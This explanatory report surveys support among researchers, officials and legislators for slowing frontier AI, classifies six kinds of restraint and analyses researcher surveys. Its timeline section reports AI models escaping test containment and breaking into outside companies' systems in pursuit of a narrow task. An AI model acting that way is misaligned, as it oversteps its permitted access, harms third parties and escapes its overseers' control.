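# Support for slowing frontier AI among AI researchers, officials and legislators

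## What counts as support for slowing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead that work, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Since 2023, many AI researchers, officials and legislators have said that it should move more slowly. One may want companies to publish their safety tests while another wants a treaty that stops the largest training runs for decades, and news reports can describe both as supporters of a slowdown.

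Much of the argument depends on two ideas, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement would begin when AI systems design and train their own, more capable successors. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May. If recursive self-improvement did begin, the pace of progress would depend far more on how much computing power the systems had than on how fast people could work.

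People who want a slowdown mostly argue that AI's capabilities are ahead of anyone's ability to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it, and that human extinction is a plausible result. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so a person can support one without believing that extinction is plausible.

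Opponents of a slowdown point first to the benefits the world would forgo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions possible breakthroughs in science, medicine and productivity. It also quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a country stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A lot of money is also at stake, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some critics doubt that warning. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), objects for a different reason. He fears the imbalance of power when the top laboratory keeps its best model for its own research, so he would open up self-improvement and "democratize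 it as much as possible".

### Six kinds of restraint

Almost everything that people have proposed under the name of slowing falls under six policies.

1. Disclosure and safety testing. Developers publish safety plans, test their models and report failures, but may build as fast as they like. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety made their case in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
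2. A conditional pause. A developer or regulator halts a system if a stated danger appears. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outran its safeguards, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
3. Building the tools to slow later. Governments and companies prepare the means of pacing, such as inspections and chip tracking, and decide afterwards whether to use them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support such work.
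4. Slowing now, jointly with rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, his own included, to slow down, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reported.
5. Pausing now, without waiting for rivals. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.
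6. A superintelligence ban. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing it, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Kinds 3 and 4 are easy to confuse in a news report, because supporters of both talk about "pacing". *The Closing Window* (2026) defines the capacity that kind 3 is meant to protect: major governments could still restrict further development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. Someone can want governments to have that capacity while hoping they never use it.

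Kind 4 also covers measures of very different strengths, so two people who both say "slow down together" may want very different limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes four ways to pace a frontier company, all listed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and gives the group's example numbers. A company could stop improving its models for a time and use all its computing power to serve customers. It could reserve at least 70% of that power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It could do its AI research only with models that are nine months old. Or outside assessors could hold it to a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12).

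A limit on frontier AI may not amount to a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train any one model, and notes that models would keep improving under the cap because better data and algorithms also raise performance.

### Why the six do not form a ladder

A person can support kind 6 without supporting all the kinds numbered before it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, but does not want anyone to build autonomous smarter-than-human machines. Someone with his view supports kind 6 and might well vote against kinds 4 and 5. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced the statement, presents its supporters as asking for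 controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development".

The signatories disagree about the meaning of the sentence they signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

A ban on superintelligence leaves room for fast progress below it only if developers can tell when they are getting close to it, as Moore's position requires. Scher and colleagues think they cannot, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They would therefore set the limit well short of superintelligence and prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Several existing models already exceed that; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times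 as much. In their view, carrying out kind 6 seriously requires a joint halt to most frontier training. Their argument seems stronger than Moore's if dangerous abilities arrive without warning, and much weaker if tests can catch them early. We can't tell which of these a signatory believes from their signature on the statement.

What counts as support also depends on how superintelligence is defined. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, uses a broader definition, under which a system need only "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court could perhaps apply that definition to systems already on sale.

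Support for a pause can depend on its terms. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal 2025 poll on a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, about 30 voters strongly supported a pause now if it were global, gave almost no support to a pause by one country, and strongly opposed never building human-level AI. Such a small, self-selected group tells us very little about researchers or officials, but it does illustrate that saying these voters supported a "pause", without stating the conditions, would have misdescribed most of them.

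### Some hard cases

Saying that AI is moving too fast does not fall under any of the six kinds of support unless the speaker also names something that a company or government should do. In December 2025, for example, Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer xAI, said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, which expressed a wish but did not commit him to any rule. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted the remark in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

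An official who wants the power to shut down a dangerous model supports kind 2. The power applies to one system after something has gone wrong, and the developer can still build the next one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws a related distinction between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. Anthropic had just paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which did not slow its competitors. A shutdown power would count as kind 3 only if it could restrain all the leading developers together.

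Support for chip export controls aimed only at China does not count. Such controls may well slow Chinese AI, but their supporters often want them so that American companies can stay ahead, and the controls do not limit AI work in the United States. The data centre bill, by contrast, uses export controls as part of a slowdown. It would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws protecting people from AI risks, as *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* describes, and would also stop data centre construction in the United States.

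The best-known request is also hard to classify. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked for the pause to be verifiable and to "include all key actors", which is kind 4. But it added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, and it didn't say whether one government should wait for another, so a signatory could have had kind 5 in mind.

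Timing also makes support hard to classify. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, another proposal of the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Someone who endorses that plan today wants a joint pause nine years from now, so their current position is closer to kind 3.

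### Whose views, and what it costs to give them

Elite opinion here means the views of three groups: AI researchers in universities and companies; officials, from national security staff to heads of government; and legislators, along with their aides and some local politicians. Four kinds of evidence show their views, and people give up something different to provide each kind.

An anonymous survey takes only a few minutes to answer. Respondents are more likely to be candid because no employer or voter will see their answers, but they do not have to think about what a slowdown would involve. Surveys also suffer from nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. For example, researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers.

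Signing a public statement puts the signer's reputation at risk, though how much depends on who else has signed. By 29 July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore hardly defying management. A signature also doesn't show whether the signer wants more than the text asks for. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, wrote beside his that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which is kind 4, while the text asks only for kind 3.

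Opponents can quote an official's speech and allies can hold the speaker to it, but giving one may require little of the speaker. Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed the employees' letter and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but no company had to change anything as a result. Company leaders' statements can also require little of them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A call to slow down if others do leaves those agreements in place.

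Of the four kinds of evidence, a legislator's vote usually has the most serious consequences. It goes on the record, it can anger donors and party leaders, and if the bill passes it changes what companies may do. A vote therefore comes closest to what economists call a revealed preference, which is what people's consequential choices suggest they want, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what they say they want. Votes are not always easy to interpret, since one bill may combine a pause with a dozen other provisions. Sponsoring a bill falls between giving a speech and voting. It takes staff time and invites attack, but a legislator can sponsor a bill while expecting it to die in committee.

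### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 break-ins

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They named no policy.
- 22 October 2025: The same institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, with Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first names, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.
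- March 2026: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data centre moratorium.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the same month.
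- 30 July 2026: Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the state legislators issued their joint statement.
- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei made his call for a slowdown. Major developers backed it, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, while China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported.
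- October and November 2026: Researchers worked on how a slowdown might be run. *Agreements Have a Clock* pointed out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner than the gap in capabilities suggests.

The break-ins that summer did more than any letter to bring officials into the debate. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the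 systems of three organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests.

All of these incidents happened in tests for which the companies had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards, and in Anthropic's three cases someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. It is fair to call this poor containment. Anthropic accepted that, but also blamed the models' behaviour, in particular their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Gottheimer, Sanders and the state sponsors all cited incidents of this kind. Altman, long a champion of rapid progress, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". People surveyed before July 2026 had not yet heard of these incidents when they answered.

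## What AI researchers say in surveys about the pace of AI

Many surveys have asked AI researchers about the future of their field, but few have asked how fast it should move. In the newest survey to ask this, more than half of the researchers appear to have favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported the result on 7 November. Sandle took it as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

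If the survey's sponsor, sample and question wording are unknown, the figure shows only that most respondents in some group of AI researchers preferred slowing or stopping frontier AI to the other options offered. The respondents may have been thousands of published researchers from across the field or a few dozen people who already worked on AI safety.

"Slowing or stopping" also combines several of the six kinds of restraint. This majority could include researchers who want the United States and China to agree on a slower pace (kind 4), an immediate halt in one country (kind 5) or a ban on superintelligence (kind 6). It could also include people who would like slower progress but oppose every law that might slow it. The share who want a halt could be anywhere from close to zero to close to half.

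The report's date matters because the debate had changed a good deal by then. In September 2026, Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, that a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had pushed the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Martin called that risk "once-abstract", and it was fairly abstract for most researchers who answered the earlier surveys.

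### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

The most direct question about the pace of AI in a large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed 2,778 researchers between 5 and 24 October 2023. All of them had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal in October 2025.

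Grace and colleagues asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make participants "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told participants to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The answers, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Preferred rate | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
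| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Before rounding, 38.4% of researchers preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower, but that lead may be due to sampling error. Grace and colleagues kept the survey short by giving most questions to only some participants, and 671 people answered a neighbouring question on whether worries about AI come from misunderstanding it. If about as many answered the question on pace, the 3.7-point lead has a margin of error of roughly 6.5 points either way. It is safer to say that researchers were evenly split, and that about 80% wanted the current speed or something close to it.

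The question measured hope about an outcome, not support for a policy. A researcher might feel most hopeful about slower AI progress and still oppose every treaty or law meant to produce it, perhaps because they expect governments to write it badly. Another might choose "current speed" and also want safety tests (kind 1), a conditional pause (kind 2) and chip tracking (kind 3). Support for restraint could therefore be higher or lower than 34.7%.

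The slower answers are closest to kind 4, if they fit any of the six kinds. Participants had to imagine every project slowing down together, so they didn't have to worry about a rival pulling ahead. The result is therefore not evidence about support for kind 5, where one country or company stops while others carry on. The question also asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who builds software to read medical scans might want the whole field to move faster but the few companies at the frontier to slow down, and the question gave them no way to say so.

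The survey offered no option to stop. Respondents who wanted a halt would presumably have chosen "much slower", but only 5% did, and three times as many chose "much faster". The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in March of that year, so researchers had probably heard of the idea. Some supporters of a short pause may have chosen "somewhat slower", since six months is a small part of five years. Even so, the results contain little evidence of enthusiasm for a long halt.

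Grace and colleagues also asked the same researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how likely different long-run outcomes would be. Of those who answered, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Asked about AI safety research, 70% said that society should give it higher priority. That is twice the share who preferred slower progress, so many researchers seem to want more safety research without wanting AI progress to slow down.

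Most participants also expected human-level AI to arrive well after the "next five years" they were asked about. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues also described an argument for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does nearly all research and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct, but saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of reaching human level. Someone who held those views in 2023 had less reason to want a slowdown than someone who now expects self-improving systems within a few years.

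### The University College London survey of 2024

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to describe researchers' concerns without asking them for forecasts. They collected 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses and believe the survey is the largest of its kind.

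This group was broader than the one AI Impacts had surveyed because it included scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Few could have worked on frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them.

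Of the researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks or that the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% includes both enthusiasts and people who see as much risk as benefit. Neither figure measures support for slowing AI, since a person can expect great benefits from AI and still want to reach them slowly.

In one survey item on pace, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2025), which leaves around three in ten who did neither. This report does not count those who disagreed as supporters of any of the six kinds of restraint, because a researcher who was happy with the speed of AI in 2024 could easily reject putting speed ahead of everything else.

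Of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though respondents were left to interpret it for themselves. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, perhaps because they expect more from it or see little point in slowing something they think is bound to happen. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

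The survey also had an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 written answers. The team sorted these by hand under 51 labels and gave a single answer up to three of them. The most common worries were about what people would do with AI:

- malicious use: 10.6%
- misuse: 9.9%
- misinformation: 8.8%
- lost jobs: 7.1%
- alignment and control of AI: 4.0%
- existential risk: 3.4%
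- the speed of development: 1.6%
- progress stalling or pausing: 1.0%

Only about 60 people gave speed as their main worry, and nearly 40 had the opposite worry. Some of the 60 were not thinking of frontier development. The sample answer O'Donovan and colleagues print under "speed" is about how quickly industry is putting AI into almost everything, which makes it hard to tell fact from fiction. They also group complaints about too little and too much regulation under one label, at 4.0%, so that figure doesn't measure support for new rules.

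O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety work that concentrates on long-term, speculative dangers. The answers do show that such dangers were not most researchers' main worry in the summer of 2024. But a wider definition, adding the labels for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, would raise the figure to as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers carried more than one of these labels. The question also asked only what worried each person most, so a researcher who thought extinction quite possible but unemployment nearly certain might well have written about jobs.

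Two other results relate less directly to restraint. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. That could mean stricter liability, which falls outside the six kinds but might slow companies by making them more careful. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which would make a pause harder to enforce because anyone with enough computers could keep improving a published model.

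### Seeing danger in speed without asking for a slowdown

Researchers may think fast AI progress is dangerous without naming it as their greatest worry. The clearest evidence comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions. The institute asked forecasters about worlds in which AI advances slowly or rapidly. The experts' forecasts implied that the risk of a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was about five times higher in the rapid world. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would go as far as killing 10% of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

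These predictions do not commit anyone to a policy. Five times a very small risk is still small, and a forecaster who expects rapid AI progress to cure major diseases might accept the extra danger. But if experts on both sides of the argument think that speed itself raises the risk, much of the disagreement over slowing must come from other questions, such as how large the benefits are and whether a slowdown could work.

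Other surveys found researchers who expect both large benefits and large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, about 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits from AI. Only 21% were simply positive. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This falls short of kind 6, because a person can rank AGI second without wanting a law against it. Many members also doubted that the danger was close, as 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

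### Two earlier surveys

The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers took place when slowing AI was hardly a political question. Its organisers wrote to 2,652 people who had published at either of two leading conferences the year before, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report respondents' forecasts of what would follow if machines came to outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 27% to a good outcome on balance, 10% to a bad outcome on balance and 2% to an extremely bad outcome. These forecasts fall under none of the six kinds and are useful mainly as a record of how hopeful researchers were before large language models became famous.

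In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI gave 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of practices and asked whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt them. Ninety-three percent agreed that a company should pause developing a system if it detected dangerous capabilities in it.

That is kind 2, a conditional pause, and no other result here comes as close to a consensus. But the statement was easy to agree with because it left open how dangerous a capability had to be, who would judge it and how long the pause would last. People who expected no such capability for decades could agree, as could people who thought current models already had one. The researchers picked the experts for their knowledge of the subject, so the 93% can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. With only 51 respondents, each person accounts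 for about two percentage points.

In an AI Impacts survey the same year, about a third of a much larger group felt more hopeful about slower progress. That result is consistent with 93% support for a conditional pause, because such a pause need not slow the rest of the field.

### How far opinion has changed

AI Impacts asked several questions in all three of its surveys, so for those questions it is possible to follow opinion over time.

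| Question, from Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

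Support for safety research grew a lot between 2016 and 2022, and researchers became less confident of a very good outcome. Both changes came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 and two widely signed warnings about AI followed within a year, and researchers forecast human-level AI 13 years earlier than they had before. Yet support for safety research rose by only two points, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. At least in that year, faster progress and public alarm did not make researchers as a group more pessimistic. The break-ins of 2026 may have had a larger effect.

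AI Impacts first asked its question about pace in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Comparing the results with the 2024 London survey gives little evidence of a trend, because the two surveys used different questions and reached different people. More researchers preferred faster progress than slower in 2023, while more rejected developing AI "as quickly as possible" than accepted it in 2024, which could suggest a turn towards caution. But only 16% chose "much faster" in 2023, and 29% agreed with "as quickly as possible" in 2024, which could suggest a turn towards speed.

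The November 2026 report calls for the same care. An increase from 34.7% in favour of slower progress to more than half in favour of slowing or stopping would be a rise of at least 15 points in three years. A real shift of that size is quite believable after the events of the summer of 2026, but a change of wording could account for most of it. The 2023 question offered the current speed as an option, and 27% of researchers chose it. If AI Impacts had removed that option and those researchers had split evenly between faster and slower, about 48% would have favoured slower progress. Asking about frontier AI instead of AI in general could have raised the figure further.

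The best test would be for AI Impacts to ask its 2023 question again at the same six conferences and journals, but "current speed" would now refer to a different pace. A researcher who was content with the pace in October 2023 and thinks AI has sped up since would have to choose "somewhat slower" to express the same preference.

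## Why researchers' survey answers differ and how far to trust them

The even split between preferences for faster and slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey reflects the views of a small minority of the researchers invited. Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Of those who answered the question on pace, 34.7% preferred slower progress.

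Call the response rate r, the share of respondents who prefer slower progress p, and the unknown share of non-respondents who do so q. The share among everyone invited is then:

rp + (1 − r)q

Of the researchers invited, 15% responded, and 34.7% of those wanted slower progress. The true share among everyone invited is therefore about 5% if none of the non-respondents wanted slower progress, and about 90% if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the 85% who didn't respond.

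Neither extreme is believable, because non-respondents would have to be unanimous on a question that divided respondents. A majority of everyone invited would prefer slower progress only if about 53% of non-respondents did, 18 points more than among respondents. The true share would be as low as 25% only if about 23% of non-respondents preferred slower progress.

The range is even wider for the University College London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of its own methods, puts the rate at 4%, roughly the share whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed. Four in ten respondents rejected developing AI "as quickly as possible". With a 4% response rate, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

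### How AI Impacts checked for bias

People who fear AI may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paid each participant $50 and sent at least four reminders. Payment helps because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and some of them may have disliked what they saw.

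The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. But seniority made little difference to views on risk. Among the highly cited group, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants.

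Imbalances of this size would not change the result on pace much. If 20% of respondents worked in industry, the share among non-respondents would be about 33%. If industry researchers were also 20 points less likely to want slower progress, support among non-respondents would be about three points lower than among respondents.

People who decline a survey because of their opinions are a bigger problem. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, it invited people who declined to explain why through a link. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, including advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts says this could mean that about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their views, though it doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and none of those people wanted slower progress, the 34.7% would fall to about 32%.

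The best check on the risk figures looks only at respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison for the question on pace. Non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by about 12 points to move the pace result by ten points in either direction, and none of these checks suggests a gap that large. The true share therefore seems likely to be between 25% and 45%, though this is a judgement.

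### Dietterich's objection to the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, participants had to assume that someone would eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he would prefer to fund careful studies of each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

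Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers take extinction seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts later added that half of the participants had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The team had also tested its questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, and had asked about extinction in three versions. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of participants put the chance above 10%.

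This answers part of the objection well. The three extinction questions do not include the assumption that machines will outperform people at everything, yet they produced slightly higher estimates than the question that does. But merely asking for a probability may suggest that the danger is serious. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

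The objection is much weaker for the question on pace, which does not mention risk and offers as many faster options as slower ones. More respondents chose faster progress than slower, which would be surprising if the rest of the survey had frightened them.

AI Impacts asked about pace in only one form, so the effect of the wording is unknown. Wording made a large difference on other questions. Some participants named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of a set of dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The choice of options also affects results. Grace and colleagues excluded 29 people who answered "other" to the question on pace. If all of them wanted a halt, the share in favour of slowing or stopping would be about 37%.

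### Who counts as an AI researcher

No official list of AI researchers exists, so each team has to make its own, and its choices affect the result. Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The London team chose its online archive partly because both academics and company researchers use it. Neither team set out to study the people who build frontier models.

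Researchers at frontier companies seem to see the future differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth, and the interviewees disagreed on how governments should respond. Company researchers may know more because they work with unreleased systems, or people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to tell which explanation is right. *Pacing the Frontier* has far more names from the frontier companies, but its organisers listed only the people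 who signed, so the percentage of readers who signed is unknown.

In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The first two groups were small and their error ranges overlap, but both gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters.

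### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field, who led those interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. He recruited most of the ten safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge that he was also on.

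Field asked when "we" should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Preferred timing | Everyone | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% | 23% | 36% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% | 40% | 29% |
| Never | 7% | 9% | 7% |

Overall, 49% wanted AGI later or never, so this group was about as divided as the AI Impacts respondents. The figure was 36% among industry researchers and 75% among safety researchers, but both groups were tiny, and a single answer could move the safety researchers' figure by ten points or more. Still, the same question can produce a clear majority for or against delay, depending on who is asked. Only the 7% who answered "never" come close to supporting a superintelligence ban (kind 6), and even they did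 not say governments should impose one.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar means, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract overstates this lack of familiarity by giving 21% as the share who had heard of the idea at all.

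People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that subject, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

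### Does knowledge cause concern?

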